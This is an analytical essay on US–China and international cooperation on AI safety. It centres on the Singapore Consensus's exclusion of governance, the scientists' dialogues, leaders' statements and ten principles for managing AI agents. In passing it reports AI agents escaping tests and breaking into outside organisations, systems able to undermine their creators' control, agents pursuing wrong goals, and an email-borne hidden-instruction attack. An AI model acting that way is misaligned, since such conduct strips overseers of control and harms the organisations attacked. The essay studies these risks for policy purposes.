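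Whether the verification tool is worth sharing depends on how much sharing it lowers the probability of an accident. Suppose the tool lets outsiders confirm that the model a company released is the one it tested, and that the probability falls by two points if the rival adopts the tool and by nothing if it does not. Sharing is worthwhile if the expected fall is more than 0.4 points, which requires a chance of adoption above one in five. Joint development could raise that chance, because each side would have more reason to trust a tool it had helped build. The tool might also let the sharing country check the rival's claims, a benefit that the inequality leaves out.

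The elicitation technique has the largest safety benefit of the three because it would help the rival notice a dangerous ability before releasing a model. But it would also improve the rival's models, and this competitive cost outweighs the benefit. Sharing would be worthwhile only if the cost fell below $1.5 billion or the total harm exceeded about $667 billion. The rival could also use the technique to build the dangerous ability on purpose. If that raised its accident probability, the country should not share the technique even at no competitive cost.

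The result also depends on how likely a government thinks accidents are. Suppose it thinks the rival's accident probability, and therefore each reduction in the table, is a tenth as large. Incident reports would then save it $0.025 billion and the verification tool $0.1 billion, and neither would be worth sharing. People who disagree about the danger can still agree to study it, as the Singapore contributors did, but their disagreement will affect what they decide to share.

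The inequality also leaves out harm inside the rival's borders. Preventing that harm would be another reason to share for a government that cares about people there, but a reason not to share for one that welcomes the rival's setbacks.

### The objection from leakage

Opponents of sharing argue that it creates a larger competitive disadvantage than it appears to, partly because safety research helps rivals build stronger systems. Bucknall and colleagues trace this worry to *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, a 2023 report by Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. People who raise this worry do not necessarily oppose cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, has since written with Chinese colleagues on AI safety.

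The other concern is espionage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories were failing to protect their key research secrets from China. He meant secrets about building powerful models, but people who know them may also work on safety. Regular exchanges could put those people in contact with a rival's intelligence services.

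American law already applies this reasoning to space. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, then a Republican congressman, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special clearance. Wolf was worried about espionage, among other things. Over the same period NASA has continued to run the International Space Station with Russia, so rivalry alone does not explain which countries American politicians let NASA work with.

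Bucknall and colleagues reply that rivals can limit the risks of cooperation by choosing its subject carefully. A rival learns nothing about how to train a model from a definition of an AI incident, and little from a tool that confirms a known fact. For riskier work, they suggest developing verification tools in the open and rewarding people who find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Early trials also suggest that researchers can run evaluations without revealing the test data. Blomquist and colleagues propose using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing a method's principles while keeping its technical details private. They do not name an intermediary, though Singapore would be an obvious choice.

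Another reply is that the field already publishes much of its safety research. Blomquist and colleagues note that open preprints and open-source software have been the norm, so a ban on formal exchange would protect little. But this also makes a formal exchange less useful. It would have to offer something unpublished, such as internal test results or accounts of near misses, which companies guard more closely.

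*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) argues from history that dialogue and cooperation can coexist with strategic rivalry. This counters the claim that rivals cannot cooperate, but it does not address the concern that a particular exchange will leak secrets.

The objection is strong against sharing elicitation techniques or testing each other's models for dangerous abilities, but much weaker against sharing incident definitions and tools for checking known claims. Someone who opposes sharing even these definitions and tools has to argue that contact itself is too dangerous, whatever its subject, and Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate that risk. The cases in between are difficult because people can misjudge what will turn out to be valuable. For example, few people who passed on the phrase "Think step by step" as a testing tip would have expected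 developers to build it into their products.

### Joint work between American and Chinese researchers

American and Chinese researchers have worked together on AI safety without waiting for their governments to settle these questions. Bucknall and colleagues counted foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and found that China overtook Britain as the largest source in 2017 and remained so in 2022, the last year with complete data, though most of the papers had no foreign co-authors. A paper by a student in Beijing and a former supervisor in California counts the same as a joint project between two laboratories, so the figures measure contact between researchers better than cooperation between institutions.

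More recent figures cover AI in general. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of publication records, puts collaboration between China and the United States at about 12.4 per cent, the highest figure for any pair of countries. That figure may be a poor guide to collaboration on safety research, because general AI papers include many on recognising images or translating text, where few people raise security objections. The 2022 safety figures predate the tariffs and much of the tightening of chip controls, so they cannot show whether joint safety work continued afterwards.

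Some researchers in the United States and China have worked together on AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues published their report in March 2025 with authors from Washington, Beijing and Shanghai. In November, Yi Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both contributed to the 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus, led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025). Its contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud and CAICT. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, so the project's leadership was Chinese and British, which makes it weaker evidence of cooperation by the United States.

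Both reports cover governance as well as safety, so researchers from rival countries can write about governance together, at least when they speak for themselves. Rivalry between their governments therefore cannot by itself explain why the Singapore organisers left governance out.

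## The argument for leaving governance out

Song and colleagues state the scope rule without giving a reason. Bengio and colleagues add only that the Consensus is scientific, "not a policy document". Readers have to reconstruct the reasons from what Singapore's ministers have said elsewhere and from older arguments about cooperation between rival states. Political scientists call the general practice depoliticization, and their work helps to define what the organisers did.

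### What depoliticization means

In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Wood defines depoliticisation as a narrowing of the boundaries of democratic politics, so that people have less choice over matters of public concern. Many later writers start from a 2006 article by Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, two British political scientists, about how ministers distance themselves from unpopular decisions. A minister can hand the decision to a separate body, as the British government did in 1997 when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. A minister can also adopt a rule and blame it later. After Britain joined the European exchange rate mechanism in 1990, ministers could present high interest rates as something the mechanism required. Or a minister can persuade voters that there is no choice, for instance by describing global competition as a force no government can resist. A central bank that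 raises interest rates still makes some people poorer, and Flinders and Buller thought the name a little misleading because the politics moves elsewhere rather than going away.

Critics found this account too focused on ministers. Wood, discussing an article he wrote with Flinders, argues that the media, interest groups and ordinary people also decide whether an issue stays political. He and Flinders distinguish governmental depoliticization, in which ministers pass decisions to technocrats, from societal depoliticization, in which people in public life stop discussing a subject. In discursive depoliticization, people may discuss a subject constantly, but as if fate had settled it or only one option existed. An issue can be depoliticized in one of these ways and fiercely political in another. Wood's example is fertility treatment, which governments often handle at arm's length while the public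 argues about it. Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, reports that later researchers took the concept well beyond economic policy and have recently turned to the backlash against rule by experts that accompanies populist politics.

None of these forms describes the Singapore scope rule well. The organisers only restricted the agenda of one meeting and the text that came out of it. No minister gave up a decision, and AI remained a subject of public debate. Song and colleagues did not present the future of AI as fate either, since they write that managing its risks will ultimately depend on "our choices".

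People can mean three things when they call a meeting of experts depoliticized. The first is that the organisers kept officials out. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957, invited people as private individuals, though they discussed arms control, which is policy. The second is that governments handed decisions to experts, as Britain did with interest rates. The third is that the writers kept policy out of the text.

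Both editions of the Singapore Consensus list contributors from government bodies, and those in the 2026 edition include staff of India's electronics ministry, the EU's AI Office and the UN Development Programme. The experts had no power to decide anything, because no government undertook to act on their list. Singapore was therefore almost the reverse of Pugwash, since officials took part but policy was left out. The political discussion took place elsewhere, such as at Teo's meeting with ministers a month later.

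### The argument in four claims

The case for the scope rule combines four claims:

- Rival governments will not agree on AI governance at present.
- If a text contains political material, one side will stay away or withdraw.
- Agreement on technical research is valuable in itself.
- Technical cooperation now will make political agreement easier later.

If all four are true, a technical text is the best one available, and leaving governance out does not mean giving up on it. Singaporean officials have said things close to the first claim. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, said in September 2026 that the point "is not to make every country regulate AI in the same way". The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports that he instead wanted common ground on a few practical matters, including when additional safeguards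 should apply to a model that crosses a capability threshold. That is a governance question, so Tan's idea of feasible common ground was wider than the scope rule allows.

The four claims are not equally important to the argument, as some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the organisers value a technical agreement at 1 and a governance agreement at 4. Suppose also that a purely technical draft is sure to succeed, while a draft covering both is either accepted by everyone or fails completely. The technical draft is then worth 1 and the wider draft is worth 5 times its chance of success, so the organisers should attempt the wider draft if they put that chance above 20 per cent. If they valued the two agreements equally, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

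If a technical agreement also creates a 25 per cent chance of a governance agreement later, it is worth 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, and the wider draft needs a chance of success above 40 per cent, rather than 20, to be the better choice. People who care most about governance should therefore be the most willing to gamble on a wider draft, unless they are confident that technical agreement leads to political agreement.

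The argument for leaving governance out relies heavily on the assumption that a failed governance chapter would have brought the technical part down with it. The organisers could have drafted a chapter, found out who objected and dropped it. They would have lost some time and perhaps some goodwill, but little else, unless merely raising the subject would have kept one side from attending. The argument depends mostly on whether it would have. Someone can accept that the US and Chinese governments will not agree on governance and still ask why scientists from both countries could not have discussed it.

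### Who joined which texts

Other recent texts on AI provide some evidence. In the table, "scientists" means researchers who put their names to a text as individuals, and "does not apply" means that a text was not open to governments or was open only to them.

| Text | Political content | US government | Chinese government | US and Chinese scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, October 2023 to April 2026 | High: limits on AI systems, independent audits, coordinated action by states | Does not apply | Does not apply | Both joined |
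| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Moderate: a general commitment to cooperate on risks | Signed | Signed | Does not apply |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Moderate: general principles for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed | Does not apply |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 edition | Low: the scope rule excludes policy research | Does not apply | Does not apply | Both joined |
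| Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition | Low to moderate: the same rule, with added material on managing risk | Does not apply | Does not apply | Both joined |
| Leaders' call on frontier AI, September 2026 | High: mandatory testing, common standards, a possible international institution | Absent | Absent | Does not apply |

If political content drove one side away, the most political texts should have the fewest participants from the two countries. The texts that governments signed fit this pattern to some extent, since neither country joined the leaders' call, which asks for the most. The scientists' texts do not fit it, since researchers from both countries signed the dialogues' statements, which make political demands, as readily as they contributed to the Singapore editions.

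### Bletchley and Paris

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on a political text about AI, since both signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration required little of them, however. The signatories agreed to develop their own policies in response to shared risks and acknowledged that national approaches might differ. Neither government had to change a law or let inspectors into a laboratory. Bletchley shows that rivals can agree on general language about governance. Its supporters sometimes claim more for it than that, but even such general language goes further than the Singapore text does.

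By the Paris summit fifteen months later, Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement, perhaps because of its political content. Britain also declined, but for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China signed.

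China's official statements suggest that it would not object to discussing governance, although accounts of the scope rule often assume that it is the country that would. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes a 2023 initiative in which the foreign ministry supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also quotes a call at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development and has reason to look for such signals, though the words are those of Chinese officials. Beijing also gives up little by supporting a global institution while Washington is sure to refuse one.

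If the American government is the reluctant party, taking policy out of a text may not be enough to bring it in. The Carnegie Endowment's list of obstacles to cooperation between the United States and China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes includes hawkish attitudes in both countries and the American administration's preference for talking about opportunity. These would obstruct a joint testing project as much as a joint policy. Consistent with this, American federal bodies are absent from both Singapore lists, even though the scope rule had already removed the material that Washington might have disliked.

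The rule could still have made it easier for other Americans to contribute. A company can let an employee comment on research priorities without much thought, but its lawyers and lobbyists would want to review a text that recommended licensing AI developers. This is probably the best defence of the rule, but the texts in the table don't test it, because none of the political ones had many contributors from the leading companies.

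### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the strongest challenge to the view that political content drives one side away. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the dialogues, which began in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

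At each meeting, the participants wrote and signed a joint statement:

- At the Oxford meeting, held at Ditchley Park, they recommended that governments make developers register powerful models. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a notice from the Berkeley research centre that Russell leads, Bengio calls on developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before training and deploying it. Russell adds that developers who cannot do so "cannot build or deploy their systems".
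- In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines, meaning things that no AI system should do. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.
- The Venice statement of September 2024 called on states to prepare for AI emergencies and to back independent audits, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents.
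- In Shanghai in July 2025 they wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, which reproduces the text from the IDAIS website, describes meetings at which the experts then presented it to Chinese officials.
- In London in April 2026 they asked states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to commit to preventing it together.

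The Singapore scope rule would exclude research on most of these proposals, but many of the people are the same. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists 19 names for the Ditchley statement, at least nine of which are also in the 2025 Singapore list. They include Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark and Zhang, five of the eight members of the Singapore planning committee.

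The overlap was closest in 2026. The London meeting took place from 17 to 19 April, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. The second Singapore exchange opened a month later. All four founders of the dialogues signed the London declaration and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore text. They were evidently willing to endorse policy demands alongside colleagues from the rival country. The Chinese signatories did not hide this, and Tsinghua, a leading state university, publicised the declaration in English and Chinese.

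The dialogues therefore show that some scientists from the two countries will sign political proposals about AI, but not that the Singapore meeting could have produced one. Their organisers invite a few dozen people, mostly senior academics who already worry about extreme risks, and everyone who signs knows in advance what the text will be about. The Singapore organisers wanted more than 100 people, including company staff and civil servants, some of whom would have struggled to get permission to sign a call for red lines.

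The scientists also chose subjects on which their governments' interests overlap. Neither the American nor the Chinese government wants an amateur to design a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Their interests conflict on advanced chips, because American export controls are meant to hold China back. Both subjects belong to governance, so the claim that rivals will not agree on governance looks true of chips but false of at least some catastrophic risks.

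The organisers could have kept the main text technical and attached a short statement on limits for participants to sign individually if they wished. Nobody would have had to leave the meeting over a statement they could ignore. The organisers might reply that newspapers would have reported only the statement, and that company staff would then have had to explain to their employers why they had taken part.

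### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable systems. That summer, AI agents had escaped from tests at several companies and broken into outside organisations. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* counts 22 leaders who signed, including Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 21 signatories, one of them the European Union, perhaps because the call remained open for more signatures. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are among the signatories, so the group is not only Western.

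The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. According to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*, they also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The leaders did not call for a slowdown.

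Neither the United States nor China signed. On its face, this supports the view that political texts drive away the great powers, and that is a plausible explanation for Washington's decision. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

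China's absence is harder to explain by the text's content, because its foreign ministry had supported an international institution for three years. China may have preferred not to sign a text drafted by two European leaders, and it may also have been waiting for Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet three days later with AI on the agenda. Neither government has published a reason, so their absence from the list does not show whether they read the text and rejected it.

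Two months after the 2026 edition repeated the scope rule, however, Singapore signed a text endorsing mandatory testing and a possible international institution, without waiting for either power. It evidently thinks it can take a position on governance and still be a neutral host, and it keeps its governance positions in a separate text from the research consensus. This fits the view that the rule applies only to one venue and doesn't reflect a belief that governance should wait.

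### What Washington and Beijing agreed between themselves

The two governments also began to discuss AI directly. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the first dialogue took place in the United States during the eighth round of their trade consultations. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, so it was the first only under that arrangement. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the new round.

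After Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Otherwise the two versions are nearly identical. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and a channel for contact between the governments about AI incidents. Publishing separate texts let the governments agree on the substance without settling what to call it, so excluding a subject is not the only way to deal with a political disagreement.

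Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Singapore text also includes testing and incident reporting as research topics. The two governments were willing to discuss how to use such methods while they argued over chips. Washington had tightened its restrictions days before the summit, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports, and China was threatening countermeasures.

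The Shenzhen summit of 19 November added an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement.

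Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding resembles one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still undecided at the time of the summit, and UDN gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks.

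These agreements are thin compared with what campaigners want. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. But the agreements are political, and two rivals reached them during a trade dispute, so the claim that rivals will not agree on governance at present is too broad. The narrower claim that the current American government will not accept international rules on what its companies may build still holds. The broader claim was a more reasonable guess in April 2025, when the Singapore organisers could not know what would happen in September 2026.

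### How much the cases can show

The strongest versions of the argument are claims that something never happens, so Bletchley and the scientists' dialogues are enough to refute them as counterexamples. These cases don't show how likely a given political proposal is to drive someone away. Both powers signed one of the three texts in the table that were open to governments. If these were independent draws from a large set of similar texts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate at which both sign would run from about 1 to 91 per cent, which is compatible with nearly any opinion on the matter.

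The texts in the table are also not independent of one another. The United States signed under Biden and stayed out twice under Trump, so the change of president and the texts' political content explain the pattern equally well. The scientists' texts share many signatories, so the five dialogue statements are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The table also contains only published texts. If a proposed declaration failed because one side refused to attend, it would have left little trace, and the table would make cooperation on governance look easier than it is.

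Reasonable views vary fairly widely on whether a Singapore text with some governance in it would have lost its Chinese or American contributors, mainly because nobody held the same meeting both with and without policy on the agenda. The closest comparison is with the dialogues, but they differed from the Singapore meeting in size, guests and host as well as subject. The evidence does shift the burden of proof slightly towards those who say contributors would have left.

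### Whether technical cooperation leads to political agreement

The easiest of the four claims to accept is that agreement on technical research is valuable in itself. A common list can help a funder defend a grant and give researchers in two countries a reason to talk. The value of this agreement depends on what stands in the way of safer AI. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them. If they are right, agreement on new research addresses only part of the problem, and its supporters need to rely more on the further claim that it will lead to political agreement.

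That idea is known in the study of international relations as functionalism. Its classic statement is *A Working Peace System*, which the Romanian-born scholar David Mitrany published in Britain in 1943. Mitrany thought that states would never surrender their sovereignty to a world government in one step, but that they would set up international agencies for practical tasks none of them could manage alone, such as running railways, shipping or aviation across borders. Specialists would run each agency, which would have only the powers its task required. As the agencies proved useful, people would come to rely on them, and governments would have more to lose from conflict and grow used to cooperating.

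The political scientist Ernst Haas turned this hope into a testable theory. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four other countries had pooled control of two industries. He argued that cooperation in one sector creates pressure to cooperate in others, which he called spillover. A common market in coal does not work well if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, so the members also had to deal with transport rates. Companies and unions then began to lobby the new institutions for further integration.

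Haas did not accept that technical work stays separate from politics. He thought cooperation spreads because technical decisions help some people and hurt others, who then organise to influence the next decision. This is awkward for the Singapore argument, which relies both on Mitrany's separation of technical work from politics to bring rivals together and on something like this spillover for their meeting to have further effects.

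The record of functionalism is mixed. In 1957 the six members of the coal and steel community created the European Economic Community, which grew into today's European Union. But the French parliament rejected a common European army in 1954, and by the mid-1970s Haas thought his theory of regional integration was becoming obsolete. Western Europe was also unusual because former enemies there had become allies under American military protection. Agencies whose members were still rivals have often worked without changing the rivalry. The International Telegraph Union, founded in 1865 and now the ITU, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived both world wars but did not prevent them. The Cold War continued even as American and Soviet experts helped to eradicate smallpox in the 1960s and 1970s.

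The closest precedent for what the Singapore organisers might hope to achieve is a 1958 meeting of scientists in Geneva. The American, Soviet and other governments wanted to know whether they could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Experts from both blocs agreed that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect most violations, and political negotiations opened that October. Soon afterwards, new American data suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the experts had thought, but the Soviet side did not want to reopen the question. The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where verification was in dispute.

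The Geneva case shows that a technical agreement between rivals can start political negotiations, and that a technical dispute can limit their outcome. But governments had called that meeting to answer a question on which a possible treaty depended. If the experts had agreed only that detecting explosions deserved more research, the diplomats would have had no technical basis for negotiations. The Singapore editions mostly contain this weaker kind of agreement. Zhang Hongjiang, a contributor to the 2025 edition, pointed to another difference at the same forum as Tan in September 2026. He said that outsiders can watch nuclear weapons more easily than AI, since weapons are physical objects.

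Haas's theory suggests one way the Singapore work could spread into politics. If laboratories in both countries adopted the same test for whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, somebody would have to decide what happens to a model that can. A shared test would make it harder for governments to avoid discussing thresholds together, and the scope rule cannot stop them from doing so elsewhere. But both sides would have to be using the test, whereas the Consensus lists tests that researchers ought to develop.

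So far, political agreement has mostly come before scientific consensus. The governments at Bletchley made a political agreement and, as a result, commissioned a scientific report, which the Singapore text builds on. The US–China dialogue may be partly due to years of contact between scientists, since the Shanghai participants put their concerns directly to Chinese officials. But it began as part of trade talks, under a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, two months after AI agents had broken into outside companies. Those talks and break-ins are likelier causes of the dialogue than a list of research topics.

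## What the 2026 edition added on policy and practice

Participants in the second exchange met on Sentosa, Singapore, on 18 and 19 May 2026 to update the research list and to discuss how companies should manage the risks of agents already in use. IMDA, the organiser, said that models had become much more capable, that it expected the use of agents to grow rapidly, and that AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks were increasing.

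Teo devoted much of her opening speech to policy. Two weeks earlier, the government had answered a question in Parliament about what Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, meant for Singapore's critical infrastructure. She expected such questions to become more searching. She said her government does not assume that "markets alone" can solve every problem. She asked companies to explain what their systems can do and what safeguards they have, and she welcomed offers to fund research projects from the list. The UN Development Programme also attended, and was working with IMDA to connect the discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

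The text that followed in July still excludes policy research. But Bengio and colleagues added a fourth research area that depends heavily on governments, a policymakers' guide to the list, a long report on managing agents, and a conclusion in which they call on governments to act.

### Why societal resilience became a fourth area

Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI systems cause. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area alongside risk assessment, development and control because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

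Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the clearest case. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and block users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), others can retrain it to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones. They also report that new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

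On that estimate, if a closed model becomes able to find flaws in hospital software this month, an open-weight model will be able to do the same within a year, and perhaps within three months. The closed model's refusals will then not stop attackers, who can use the open one, so hospitals will need to have repaired the flaws. Research on resilience therefore includes tools for repairing software faster, AI systems that specialise in defence, and ways of reporting and responding to incidents.

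AI developers cannot do much of this work themselves. Companies that make DNA would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments would have to prepare for terrorists who use AI, which Bengio and colleagues think may be "particularly crucial in the coming months". They also want research on institutions for a world with many AI agents, including marketplaces, reputation systems, contracts, and bodies that could penalise unacceptable behaviour. Research on institutions that can penalise behaviour is hard to distinguish from the policy research that the scope rule excludes.

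### A guide for policymakers

The note "Research Priorities by Policy Area" rearranges the research list for readers who know a problem but not the technical field. It covers seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Each entry explains what is at stake, then lists research directions and the sections that discuss them by number.

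The aim on cyber misuse is to keep testing and defence ahead of attackers. The entry lists better forecasts of how attackers might use AI, harder tests of models' hacking abilities, tools that help defenders repair software, and monitoring of groups of agents to detect coordinated attacks. It also includes shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

The entry on open-weight models begins with tests before release, in which testers would deliberately retrain a model to cause harm, because attackers can do the same afterwards. Developers could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues consider the hardest safeguard to remove later. Other directions include methods for permanently removing dangerous knowledge from a model and for tracing a harmful model to its source.

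An official who runs a research fund could turn either entry into a call for proposals. Someone at a standards body could see which tests still lack a reliable version, and a diplomat could see that rivals might cooperate on incident reporting. But a regulator deciding whether a company may release an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities would get little help. The entry does not specify what result should stop a release, who should run the test, or what happens if the developer ignores it. Bengio and colleagues say the directions are the ones experts judge most urgent, but do not explain how the experts decided.

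The difficulty is clearest in the entry on child safety, where Bengio and colleagues write that the science is "comparatively mature" and that the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. For standardisation and adoption, the most useful next step may be a rule or an agreement among companies rather than more research, and a list of research priorities would not include that.

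Some entries depend on governance being in place. For example, the note recommends chip functions that companies or states could use to prove that they are "honoring commitments", but those commitments would first have to be agreed.

### Ten principles for managing agents

The companion report covers AI agents in use. A person may notice a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have deleted a file or sent a payment. Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing this risk, describe official guidance and company practice for each, and divide the work among developers, the organisations that use agents, and cloud providers.

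The table summarizes each principle. The last four columns, one per jurisdiction, show whether the companion report cites a source from that jurisdiction when it describes official guidance under the principle.

| Principle | What it asks for | US | China | Singapore | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access its current task needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, and on whose authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
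| Auditability | Records let investigators reconstruct what an agent did | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Validated deployment | Tests and release conditions fit the agent's autonomy and setting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands deliberate attacks | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Multi-agent stability | Faults do not spread and grow as agents interact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
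| Runtime assurance | The agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interruptibility | People can stop, redirect or reverse an agent, and it cannot prevent them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legibility | People can understand why an agent acted | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human oversight | People make the decisions at set points, depending on the risk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

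Chinese sources appear under all ten principles, Singaporean and EU sources under seven, and American sources under six. All four appear together under only two. A "No" means that no source from that jurisdiction is cited, though it may still have relevant guidance.

The sources also differ in legal force. The EU's AI Act is law, but the articles the companion report cites mostly concern "high-risk" systems, a legal category that will not include every agent. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, yet Bengio and colleagues describe it as "mandating" checks after release. One of the American sources on multi-agent stability is a request for information, in which officials ask the public questions. It shows that they consider the subject important, but not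 that they have settled on an answer.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They cover only risks specific to agents, do not cover how to retire an agent safely, and call their findings exploratory because the techniques and the official guidance are both new. Most importantly, the controls deal with agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not with agents that work as their developers built them and still pursue the wrong goal, which is one of the dangers that most worry many safety researchers.

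The companies' own evidence shows that some of the controls are weak. Human oversight often means an agent asks for permission before it acts. Anthropic and Perplexity both warned American officials of approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they start approving them without reading. The usual response is to have the agent ask only about actions that are risky or hard to reverse, but then someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

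### Least privilege in practice

Least privilege comes from computer security, where engineers have used it since the 1970s. An agent that arranges a company's meetings, for example, needs to read calendars and send invitations, so it is given access to those functions but not to the payroll system. If the agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, the attacker can disrupt some meetings but cannot tamper with payroll.

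The companion report's version is stricter than fixed permissions. An agent's access should change with its task, and the agent should need fresh authorisation for anything beyond that task. An agent that has to book a paid venue for one meeting would get permission for that payment and lose it afterwards.

Singapore's are the most direct of the official sources. Bengio and colleagues quote IMDA's framework as telling developers to apply least privilege to the tools each agent can use. They cite version 1.5, dated 20 May 2026, the day after the meeting ended. The summary of the original January version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is gentler, saying that organisations "could" limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems. A draft from Singapore's cybersecurity agency also advises organisations to give agents only the privileges they need.

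The Chinese guidance responds to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread very quickly in early 2026 and can run directly on a user's computer. China's industry ministry advised those who deploy it to limit it to the permissions it needs and not to run it with administrator rights, which would give it control of the whole machine. An alliance of Chinese AI organisations recommended strict limits on what such agents do and regular reviews of their permissions.

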